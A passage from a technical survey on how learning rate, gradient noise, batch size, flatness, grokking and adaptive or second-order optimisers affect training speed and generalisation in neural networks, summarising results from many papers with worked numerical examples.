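Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, found that the edge of stability speeds up learning on some examples and slows it on others. They used full-batch GD to train a network to tell cars from trucks. When it reached the edge, they split the run into two branches, one that kept its learning rate and one that halved it. At equal values of learning rate times number of steps, the branch at the edge had a lower loss on unusual images and on images with deliberately wrong labels, while the other had a lower loss on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes. With cross-entropy, only the wrongly labelled images benefited from staying at the edge. Fitting wrong labels sooner does not help on new examples, so these results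 count against a general rule that the edge improves generalisation.

Sharpness is also only one of many numbers that describe the curvature. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) model training with a large learning rate as a process that keeps moving over a set of weights without settling at a point. They bound the worst generalisation gap on that set by its "sharpness dimension", which depends on all the eigenvalues of the Hessian. This helps explain why networks with equal sharpness can generalise differently, but it doesn't bound the test error itself.

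### Large steps that keep the loss high

With SGD, a large learning rate can stop the training loss from falling for a long time. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, starting at several different rates and reducing the rate once later in training. The training loss stayed roughly constant during the large-rate phase, but the networks generalised better when that phase was longer. Test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the rate and the schedule.

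Such a plateau can occur when the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss. Suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ predicts $\theta^2$, the correct output is 1 and the loss is $(1-\theta^2)^2/4$. At a learning rate of 1.2, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, where the loss is 0.054 and 0.022 respectively. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that the same happens with random inputs if they vary little enough.

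As in least squares, the high loss sustains the noise of SGD. Each SGD step is equivalent to a full-batch step on labels with random errors added, so a plateau at loss $\delta$ acts like label noise of constant strength. In a diagonal linear network, under conditions that allow sparse recovery, this noise shrinks the unneeded coefficients towards zero exponentially fast, while the others fluctuate by an amount of order $\sqrt{\eta\delta}$. Reducing the learning rate then lets the network fit the data with the sparse solution. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise similarly leaves only a few distinct features active for each input in deep networks. In experiments they found sparser features after longer plateaus, but they have no proof beyond simple models.

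In this mechanism, the better solution requires a slow start, because an early fall in the loss would remove the noise that selects it. The delay is shorter when the plateau is higher, since the coefficients take a time of order $1/\delta$ to settle. Using a small learning rate with artificial noise doesn't avoid the delay. Li and colleagues added noise to the inputs of every activation function in a small-rate network and reduced it later. This raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.72 points, but in the experiment with patches, the network with added noise also learned the patch only after the noise was reduced.

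### Large steps that speed up training

In logistic regression, large and initially unstable steps can also make training faster overall. If a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite weights, because larger weights in the right direction always reduce it further. Its curvature approaches zero as the loss falls, so any fixed learning rate eventually becomes stable.

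Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, proved that if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds the number of examples, gradient descent stops oscillating after a number of steps at most proportional to $\eta$. Over the next $t$ steps, its loss falls like $1/(\eta t)$, up to logarithms. For a run of $T$ steps, they therefore choose a rate proportional to $T$. The run may oscillate for up to half of its steps, but it still ends with a loss of order $1/T^2$. On one data set with two examples, gradient descent at any constant rate that never lets the loss rise ends with a loss of at least order $1/T$. For 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are 0.000001 and 0.001.

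The oscillating phase is in fact much shorter than that bound suggests. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, showed that for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with a fixed, small enough margin, its worst-case length grows like

$$(\log \eta)^{k}, \qquad k = \min\{n-2,\,d-2\}.$$

With two examples or two dimensions, the length doesn't grow with $\eta$. This allows rates that are exponentially large in $T^{1/k}$, and the final loss is then at most of order $e^{-aT^{1/k}}/T$ for some constant $a$. The improvement is large for $k=1$ but shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. With ten examples in ten dimensions and $a=1$, this bound falls below $1/T^2$ only after about $2\times10^{11}$ steps.

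*Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. With learning rates small enough to keep the loss falling, GD needs about $1/\lambda$ steps in the worst case, apart from logarithms. With large rates, it needs about $1/\lambda^{2/3}$ steps in general. This improves to about $1/\sqrt\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, which matches Nesterov's accelerated method. For $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $1/\lambda$ is 1,000,000, $1/\lambda^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $1/\sqrt\lambda$ is 1,000. Under additional assumptions on the data, GD diverges from almost every start once the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds a constant times $1/(\lambda\log(1/\lambda))$.

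Large steps also speed up the guarantee on test loss. When a margin separates the classes in the whole distribution, GD with large steps and a suitable penalty reaches the best known upper bound on test loss in about $n^{2/3}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Without either the large steps or the penalty, the known analyses give about $n$ steps. For a million examples, that is roughly 10,000 steps compared with a million.

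It is less clear whether a large learning rate also finds a better boundary. With any fixed rate, GD approaches the widest-margin boundary, so the rate makes no difference in the limit. When the rate grows with the number of steps, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues could not prove that the final margin is good, and relied on a general bound that uses only the low training error. In logistic regression, a large rate therefore causes early oscillation and faster convergence later, but has no proven gain in test error over a small-rate run that trains for long enough.

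## Does gradient noise help deep networks generalise, and is it slow?

In least squares, the noise in SGD's gradients never lowers the test loss when SGD reuses its examples. A deep network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways, so noise could also affect which fit SGD reaches. Researchers usually test this by changing the batch size, which changes both the noise and the number of steps in an epoch. Much of the disagreement since 2016 comes from confusing these two effects.

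### Learning rate divided by batch size

The gradient of a random batch of $B$ examples equals the full gradient plus a random error, whose variance is proportional to $1/B$ if the batch is a small part of the training set. SGD multiplies this error by the learning rate $\eta$, so each step adds noise to the weights with variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. If the learning rates of all steps sum to $t$, there are $t/\eta$ steps, and the total variance is proportional to

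$$\frac{t}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2}{B} = t\,\frac{\eta}{B}.$$

For example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 128 and 50 steps at a rate of 0.2 with batches of 256 have the same sum of learning rates, 10, and the same total noise. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, the temperature. They expect two runs with the same temperature and number of epochs to perform similarly on both training and test data. This holds only while the learning rate is well below the limit at which training becomes unstable. Beyond some batch size the rate can't be raised, so larger batches reduce the noise.

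*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) reported that, across a range of networks and data sets, a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size went with wider minima and better generalisation. Its theory assumes a particular relation between the noise and the curvature of the loss. *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (Luo and Wang, 2020) found in numerical tests that the theory may not hold outside that special case.

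### Why flat minima might be better

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, argued that noise improves generalisation because it drives the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones. The loss on new examples, or test loss, differs slightly from the training loss, so its minimum is in a slightly different place. Suppose that both losses rise by $\lambda d^2/2$ at a distance $d$ from their minima, and that the minima are 0.01 apart. At the training minimum, the test loss is 0.05 above its own minimum if the curvature $\lambda$ is 1,000, but only 0.0005 above if $\lambda$ is 10.

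Noise also makes it harder for the weights to stay in a sharp minimum. A random displacement of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 5 where the curvature is 1,000 and by 0.05 where it is 10. Keskar and colleagues suggested that with large batches the noise is too weak to push the weights out of the first basin they reach.

Later measurements support the idea that the noise is strongest in sharp directions. Zhang and colleagues derived that the noise depends on the average squared curvature of the individual examples' losses, while the curvature of the training loss is the average of their curvatures. If every example has a curvature of 1 in one direction, and 1% of examples have a curvature of 100 in another direction while the rest have none, the average curvature is 1 in both directions, but the average square is 1 in the first and 100 in the second. With cross-entropy, the examples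 with the largest curvature tend to be curved along the sharpest directions of the training loss. Zhang and colleagues found no such link with squared error, which explains why the noise grows faster than the curvature only with cross-entropy.

### The same function can be sharp or flat

The main objection to this account is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function.

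Suppose a unit has one incoming weight $a$ and one outgoing weight $b$, and there is one training example with input 1 and output 1. The loss is $(ab-1)^2/2$, and the sharpness at a perfect fit is $a^2+b^2$. This is 2 for $a=b=1$ and about 100 for $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although both networks make the same prediction for every input. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) extended the argument to other ways of rewriting a model's parameters. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that a flatness measure normalised to withstand one kind of rescaling can still change under others, such as rescaling neuron by neuron.

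However, $a^2+b^2$ is at least 2 when $ab=1$, so rescaling can make a flat solution arbitrarily sharp but can't make a sharp one arbitrarily flat. Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that the objection therefore shows only that sharp solutions can generalise, not that flat ones can overfit.

Qiao and Wang proved that, among networks with one input, one hidden layer and logistic loss, flat ones can fit random labels. For $n$ evenly spaced inputs with any labels, they constructed a network that predicts every label correctly with an output of size $\gamma$ and has sharpness at most of order $(n^2\gamma+1)e^{-\gamma}$. With 100 examples and $\gamma = 30$, this is about 0.00000003, ignoring constants. The network is flat because the logistic loss barely changes once the outputs are large, whether or not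 the network has learned a real pattern.

The same kind of network can't do this with squared error, since earlier work had proved that flat solutions don't overfit noisy outputs. Qiao and Wang also proved part of that guarantee for logistic loss. Flat solutions generalise well on the part of the input range where their predictions are still uncertain, provided they already have a fairly low test loss. These theorems describe sets of solutions and don't establish which of them training reaches.

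### Large batches or too few steps?

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images, handwritten digits and speech, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained until the loss stopped improving. Every network reached a training accuracy of at least 98%, but the large-batch versions were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data. They measured sharpness by how much the loss could rise within a small box around the solution, and found the large-batch solutions 9 to 220 times sharper.

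The test accuracy of the large-batch runs didn't peak and then decline, so the gap wasn't caused by ordinary overtraining. But these runs had fewer steps per epoch as well as less gradient noise. With 50,000 images, an epoch takes 196 steps with batches of 256 and 10 with batches of 5,000.

Hoffer and colleagues attributed the gap to this difference in steps. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128, or 256 for one network. A 44-layer image classifier reached 92.8% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images with small batches and 86.1% with large ones. Raising the learning rate for large batches brought accuracy to 89.3%, and computing batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's activations) over groups of 128 images brought it to 90.5%. When they also trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that both runs took the same number of steps, the large-batch network reached 93.1%.

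This experiment shows that large batches are harmless in themselves, but it doesn't show that noise is unimportant. Hoffer and colleagues raised the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size, which keeps $\eta^2/B$ the same. The large-batch run therefore had about as much noise per step as the small-batch run, and it took as many steps.

Practitioners usually lowered the learning rate when validation error stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues also found that if they continued at the high rate past this point, validation error stayed level for a long time but dropped further once they lowered the rate. They explained this by noting that the distance from the starting weights grows logarithmically with the number of steps, which implies that reaching a minimum of width $d$ takes about $e^d$ steps.

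Smith and colleagues then tried to separate noise from the number of steps. They trained a type of image classifier called a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with momentum, and searched for the best learning rate separately at each batch size. When they fixed the number of epochs at 200, accuracy was the same for all small batches and fell for large ones. The large-batch runs also had a higher training loss, so this comparison couldn't distinguish poor generalisation from unfinished training. They therefore also fixed the number of steps at 9,765:

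| Batch size | Epochs | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Raising the batch size from 2,048 to 16,384 for the same number of steps cut the final training loss by two thirds but lowered test accuracy by 2.4 points. Smith and colleagues checked that stopping the 16,384 run earlier didn't improve its test accuracy. Between batch sizes of 256 and 2,048, however, the lower noise of larger batches improved both training loss and test accuracy. Hoffer and colleagues' result fits this pattern, since their large batches of 4,096 are below the size at which accuracy drops sharply.

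Smith and colleagues also varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs at a batch size of 64. Over this range, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the one that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of 2. Tuning the learning rate to minimise training loss on a long run would therefore give a rate too low for the best test accuracy. Test accuracy stopped rising after about 800 epochs, and without batch normalisation it began to fall after 400. All of these results used one family of learning-rate schedules, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other schedules might not follow the same pattern.

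### Matching SGD without noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, asked whether full-batch GD could replace SGD altogether. They relied on an earlier result that SGD with small but finite steps approximately follows the gradient of a modified loss. If an epoch has $m$ batches with losses $L_1,\dots,L_m$, the modified loss is

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^m\|\nabla L_j(w)\|^2.$$

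The extra term penalises weights at which individual batches still have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel in the average. GD has only one batch, so the term vanishes wherever the full gradient is zero. Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to GD explicitly, computing it over fixed blocks of images.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random flips and crops of the images, and improved GD one change at a time:

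| Training | Steps | Epochs | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 300 | 95.70% |
| GD, same number of epochs | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| GD, trained longer | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also with a limit on gradient size | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also with the penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

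GD trailed SGD mostly because it optimised poorly. Longer training recovered 12 of the 20 points, and limiting the gradient recovered another 6.5 by making training more stable, although the loss still spiked at times. GD then had about the same training loss as SGD but an error of about 6%, compared with SGD's 4%, so the remaining gap was in generalisation, and the penalty closed it. Adding the penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), as expected if SGD already behaves as though it had the penalty.

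The random flips and crops still added noise. Geiping and colleagues removed it by generating ten versions of each image in advance and training on this fixed set. GD then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. On the original images alone, GD reached 89.17% and carefully tuned SGD 90.07%.

Noise therefore gives a benefit that a penalty can also give. The instability that Geiping and colleagues had to reduce may also explain part of the drop in Smith and colleagues' table, where the training loss rises at the two largest batch sizes. GD was faster than SGD in steps, taking 39 times fewer, but slower in computation. It did about 20 times as much work, because it made ten times as many passes through the data and the penalty needs a second gradient computation for each image.

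### Slow drift after the training loss reaches zero

As in least squares, SGD stops at a perfect fit, but adding fresh random errors to the labels at every step keeps it moving. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that, with this label noise, the loss first falls almost to zero and the weights then move slowly along the set of perfect fits.

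This drift comes from the shape of the valley that the perfect fits form. Suppose that the random errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\lambda = \eta\sigma^2/B$. The errors make the weights jitter across the valley, and by the same balance as in least squares, the variance in each direction across it is about $\lambda/2$. In a direction with curvature $h$, this raises the average loss by $\lambda h/4$. The increase is smaller where the valley is wider, so the jittering weights are on average pushed towards the wider parts. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of a regularised loss, which for small learning rates is

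$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2L(w), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

The second term penalises the total curvature. For larger learning rates, the penalty weighs the largest curvatures more heavily than the others.

Each step moves the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient of this loss, so the drift per step is proportional to $\eta\lambda = \eta^2\sigma^2/B$. The number of steps the drift takes is therefore proportional to $B/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$, while the number needed to fit the data is proportional to $1/\eta$. Lowering the learning rate tenfold makes the fitting phase ten times as long and the drift a hundred times as long.

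The model with output $ab$ and target 1 shows the two time scales. Suppose training uses a batch size of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, and starts at $a=3$ and $b=1/3$, where the sharpness is about 9. The flattest fit is $a=b=1$. On average, each step shrinks $a^2-b^2$ by a fraction of about $\eta^2\sigma^2$.

| Learning rate | Steps to remove 99% of an error in the output | Steps to shrink $a^2-b^2$ to 37% |
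|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 50 | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | about 500 | about 1,000,000 |

The drift doesn't improve the predictions in this model, because every fit has $ab=1$. It does in an example from Blanc and colleagues, who tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements, using a model with enough parameters for a matrix of full rank. SGD quickly reached zero training error with and without label noise. The test error stayed high without the noise, but with it fell to zero over a much longer time, consistent with the $1/\eta^2$ scale. The penalty here favours matrices of low rank, like the true one.

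Damian and colleagues tested the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from two sets of weights that fitted the training images perfectly but had test accuracies of 76% and 48%. SGD with randomly changed labels moved away from both, and the trace of the Hessian fell. Starting from the first set, it matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, and starting from the second, it came within 1 point.

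In these runs, anyone who stopped when the training loss levelled off would have missed the improvement. But the slowness doesn't itself improve the model. A smaller learning rate both slows the drift and weakens the penalty. Blanc and colleagues suggest adding the penalty explicitly to speed up the second phase.

### Noise can also lead to sharper minima

The squared-error results of Blanc and colleagues and of Damian and colleagues concern models with a single output. With several outputs, SGD's noise can move the weights towards sharper solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. They assumed that SGD with a small learning rate minimises the modified loss that Geiping and colleagues used, and calculated exactly which solutions minimise it. Among the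 weight settings with the lowest training loss, these solutions have the batch gradients that fluctuate least.

The fluctuations and the sharpness agree only if the noise in the labels is equally strong for every output and uncorrelated between them. Suppose that a network has two inputs, two outputs and two layers, and that the correct outputs equal the inputs plus noise. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 in the first output and $s$ in the second. Each output then depends on one lower and one upper weight, whose product must be 1. Xu and colleagues' formula gives the trace of the Hessian at the solution that SGD selects:

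| Noise in second output, $s$ | Trace at SGD's solution | Lowest possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 146 | 8 |

The extra sharpness comes from the weights that serve the less noisy output. The gradient for an upper weight contains the noise of its own output multiplied by signals from the lower layer, and every lower-layer signal feeds into the gradients for both outputs. Any large lower weight therefore amplifies the gradient noise from the noisier output. SGD reduces these fluctuations by making the lower weight for the less noisy output small and its upper weight large, which increases the curvature.

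All the solutions in the table make the same predictions, so neither the flattening nor the sharpening changes the test error in this model. In experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers, Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions when the label noise was more uneven. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from SGD to GD. They suggest that uneven noise may also cause sharpening in language models, since some words are much easier to predict than others. Their theory describes where training ends but not how long it takes. It covers only small learning rates, so it does not apply to the edge of stability, where large learning rates limit the sharpness.

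### Grokking

A network can also improve without gradient noise, long after it has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small data sets generated by simple algorithms. In some runs, accuracy on new examples was still at chance after the network had memorised its training set, and rose to 100% much later.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced this delay to the size of the weights. When they plotted the losses against the norm of the weights, the training loss was L-shaped, low for all norms above some value, while the test loss was U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly but do badly on new examples until weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, brings their norm into that range. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.001%,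 reducing them to a third of their size takes about 110,000 steps, even if the network fitted its training set in the first 1,000.

Using this account, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, text and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks. Similarly, the penalised diagonal networks described earlier reached a good solution about a hundred times sooner when they started from small weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples. They also induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding inputs with no useful information.

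In grokking, as in the drift under label noise, a model first fits its data and then moves slowly towards a simpler fit. But a different force moves the weights in grokking, and the delay can be avoided. A longer delay isn't a sign of quality, since Power and colleagues found that networks needed more training to generalise when they had fewer examples.

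## Do faster optimisers generalise worse?

Many optimisers reach a given training loss in fewer steps than SGD because they take relatively larger steps in the directions that SGD learns slowly. In the earlier least-squares example with two directions, this made Newton's method nearly ideal for one model but doubled the excess risk of the other. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether the fast optimisers used for deep networks generalise worse than SGD.

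### Rescaling the slow directions

Instead of building up momentum, preconditioned methods multiply the gradient by a matrix $P$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,P\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

$P$ is the identity matrix for GD, the inverse Hessian for Newton's method, and the inverse Fisher information matrix for natural gradient descent. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to each change in the weights. In least squares, it is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, so natural gradient descent learns all directions at the same speed, as Newton's method does.

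Inverting such a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, which is far too slow for large networks. Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam use a diagonal $P$ instead, so each weight has its own step size. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the step by the square root of that average. If one weight's gradient stays at 1 and another's stays at 0.01, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both about equally far.

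Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat each weight matrix as a whole. Muon splits the averaged gradient of a matrix into perpendicular components, each with a strength (its singular value), and sets all the strengths to 1. If the strengths are 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far along the first component as along the second, while Muon moves equally far along both.

Worst-case theory doesn't explain the speed of adaptive methods. In the survey by Wang and Choromanska, Adam's guaranteed rate on non-convex problems is slightly worse than SGD's, but in experiments adaptive methods usually reach a lower training loss in fewer steps.

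### Features that occur only once

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a classification problem in which adaptive methods fit the training data perfectly but fail on new examples. The labels are 1 and −1. The first input equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has private inputs, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Examples with label 1 have one private input, and those with label −1 have five. Only the first input helps to classify new examples.

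Suppose there are 100 training examples, 60 of them with label 1, and all weights start at zero. The first gradient is proportional to 100 for the first input, 20 for each constant input and ±1 for each private input. GD ends with a weight of about 0.97 on the first input and 0.01 on each constant input. Its output is about 0.99 for a new example with label 1 and −0.94 for one with label −1, so it classifies both correctly.

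Adaptive methods divide each gradient by its own size, so all the weights grow equally fast and end at 0.25 or −0.25. For a training example with label −1, the first three inputs contribute 0.25 and the five private inputs contribute −1.25, so the output is −1, which is correct. Every new example with label −1 has private inputs that did not appear in training, so the model outputs 0.25 and classifies it as positive. The test error is 40% here and approaches 50% as the two classes become equally common.

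GD learns rare inputs slowly, which helps it generalise in this problem because those inputs are specific to the training set. If they also appeared in new data with the same relation to the labels, learning them sooner would help.

### Comparisons on deep networks

Wilson and colleagues also compared optimisers on four deep-learning tasks. For every method, they tried at least five learning rates and two ways of lowering the rate during training, and left the other settings at their defaults. On CIFAR-10, the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had a test error of 9.60%, compared with 7.65% for SGD. The adaptive methods were ahead at first, but from epoch 50 SGD had the lower test error, although its training error was still higher. By epoch 100, SGD was ahead on both.

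The differences on language tasks were smaller. In sentence parsing, Adam reached a score of 91.11 on held-out data after 6 epochs. SGD needed 18 epochs to match it and peaked at 91.24 after 31. Adam would have been the better choice for someone with limited compute.

Later work traced part of the gap to weight decay. To apply it, practitioners often added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, and Adam then rescaled the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. A weight whose gradients are typically 1 therefore shrank about 100 times less than an equally large weight whose gradients are typically 0.01. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed later in 2017, shrinks every weight by the same fraction, separately from the gradient step. According to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this often improves generalisation.

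The other reply is that unequal tuning can account for most claimed speedups. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, cite a 2021 benchmark by Schmidt and colleagues that found this, and also found that the best optimiser depends on the problem. Wen and colleagues found the same for language models. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, another adaptive method, so comparing them at the same value favours one of them.

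Equal tuning doesn't remove every difference between optimisers. Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and its schedule separately for each optimiser and trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. With a convolutional network, SGD did better than Adam on corrupted images and learned features that were more useful for other tasks. With a transformer, Adam did better on both. In the benchmark from *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), SGD and Adam both reached a validation accuracy of 0.92 with a learning-rate schedule, but SGD fell to 0.80 with a fixed rate. So the weakness that Wilson and colleagues found in adaptive methods is real for some convolutional networks but doesn't extend to all networks.

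### Which perfect fit the preconditioner selects

Least squares shows when preconditioning helps. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, studied linear models with more parameters than examples. Started from zero, preconditioned descent with a fixed $P$ converges to

$$\hat w_P = P X^\top (X P X^\top)^{-1} y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ lists the outputs. This is the perfect fit with the smallest value of $w^\top P^{-1} w$. For GD, it is the fit with the smallest weights. For natural gradient descent, it is the fit with the smallest mean squared output on new inputs.

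In the earlier example, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 1, GD ends at (0.2, 0.4). Suppose that in new data the two inputs are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 0.25 and 1. Natural gradient descent then multiplies the gradient of the first weight by 4 and ends at (0.5, 0.25). If the true weights are (0, 0.5), the excess risk is 0.02 for GD and 0.125 for natural gradient descent. If they are (1, 0), so that the signal lies in the slow direction, the excess risk is 0.32 for GD and 0.125 for natural gradient descent.

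Natural gradient descent reaches a different solution from gradient descent (GD) only if it uses information about how new inputs vary. If the Fisher matrix is computed from the training examples alone, every step stays within the span of those examples, and training ends at GD's solution. Amari and colleagues therefore estimate the matrix from extra unlabelled data.

They derived exact formulas for the test error at convergence when the numbers of parameters and examples are both large. The table gives the results of these formulas for a model with two parameters per example, in which half the directions have eigenvalues 20 times as large as those of the other half.

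| | GD | Natural gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Error from fitted noise, as a multiple of the noise variance | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| Signal missed, true weights equally large in all directions | 21% | 50% |
| Signal missed, slow directions explain as much of the output as fast ones | 117% | 50% |

Natural gradient descent always has the lowest possible error from noise. Both it and ordinary gradient descent fit the noise completely, but natural gradient descent finds the fit that least affects outputs on new inputs. Structure in the target that the model can't express acts like additional noise, so it also favours natural gradient descent.

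Either method can have the lower total error, depending on the signal. In the last row, GD misses so much of the signal that predicting zero everywhere would give a lower error. In the middle row, GD has the lower total error if the variance of the signal is more than about 4.7 times that of the noise, and natural gradient descent has the lower error otherwise.

Plain GD generalises better when the labels are clean and the target depends mainly on the directions in which the data vary most. Preconditioning does better when the target depends on directions in which the data vary little, or when much of the label variation is noise to the model. The claim about noise holds only when training runs to convergence. If training stops early, GD may have lower error on noisy data even where natural gradient descent would eventually do better, because GD has fitted less of the noise by then.

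A preconditioner between those of gradient descent (GD) and natural gradient descent can be faster than GD without losing accuracy. Amari and colleagues proved this for kernel regression with early stopping, using $P = (\Sigma+\alpha I)^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ describes how new inputs vary and $\alpha$ controls how much the method resembles GD. With the right $\alpha$, the method reaches the best possible error rate in a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, while GD typically needs about $n^{2/3}$ steps. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 9 steps compared with 460. However, the right $\alpha$ depends on the target function, which is unknown in advance.

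Amari and colleagues checked the predictions on small two-layer networks that learned to imitate another network. They compared test errors once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value, so all runs had fitted the data about equally well. As they added label noise, GD's test error rose faster than natural gradient descent's. Natural gradient descent also had the lower test error when the imitated network was too complex for the small network to copy, or when it differed from the small one mostly along slow directions. The theory doesn't cover Adam, whose $P$ changes during training.

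### Information that second-order methods discard

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) gave a different reason for caution in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. Whitening transforms the inputs so that they vary equally in all directions. In linear least squares, Newton's method on the original data makes the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data.

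Wadia and colleagues' argument applies to networks with a fully connected first layer whose random starting weights favour no direction. Such a network can use the inputs only through the inner products between pairs of examples, which measure how similar the examples are. If there are at least as many input dimensions as examples, whitening makes all pairs of examples equally dissimilar, so the inner products contain no information. When Wadia and colleagues whitened CIFAR-10 training and test images together, and there were fewer images than dimensions, linear models and small networks trained on them did no better than chance.

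Whitening the training images alone had a milder effect, which shrank as the data set grew. Networks trained on whitened images reached the same training accuracy in up to 100 times fewer epochs, but their test performance was about 20% worse even on the largest data sets. A convolutional network trained on ordinary images with unregularised Gauss–Newton, a second-order method, showed the same pattern. It reached its best validation loss in about 100 times fewer steps than with GD, and had a lower training loss but a higher test loss.

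Amari and colleagues showed that, in linear models with more parameters than examples, training with a preconditioner computed from the training set reaches the same solution as GD. The harm this argument predicts can therefore appear in such models only if training stops before convergence. Wadia and colleagues did stop training their linear models at the lowest validation error.

Mixing GD with the Gauss–Newton method also removed the generalisation penalty in their experiments. They trained on 10,240 images with the preconditioner $((1-\lambda)B+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $B$ is the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian. Training with every value of $\lambda$ below 1 reached its best validation loss in fewer steps than GD, and values around 0.5 also gave a lower test loss. Practical second-order methods usually include a term like $\lambda I$, so their generalisation suffers less than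 that of the unregularised versions.

### Speed on language models

Language models have since become the main testing ground for fast optimisers. Wen and colleagues, whose latest results are from October 2026, compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to 520 million parameters, they changed one setting of each optimiser at a time until no change helped, and repeated this search for different amounts of training data. They measured how much more data AdamW needed than each of the others to reach the same validation loss.

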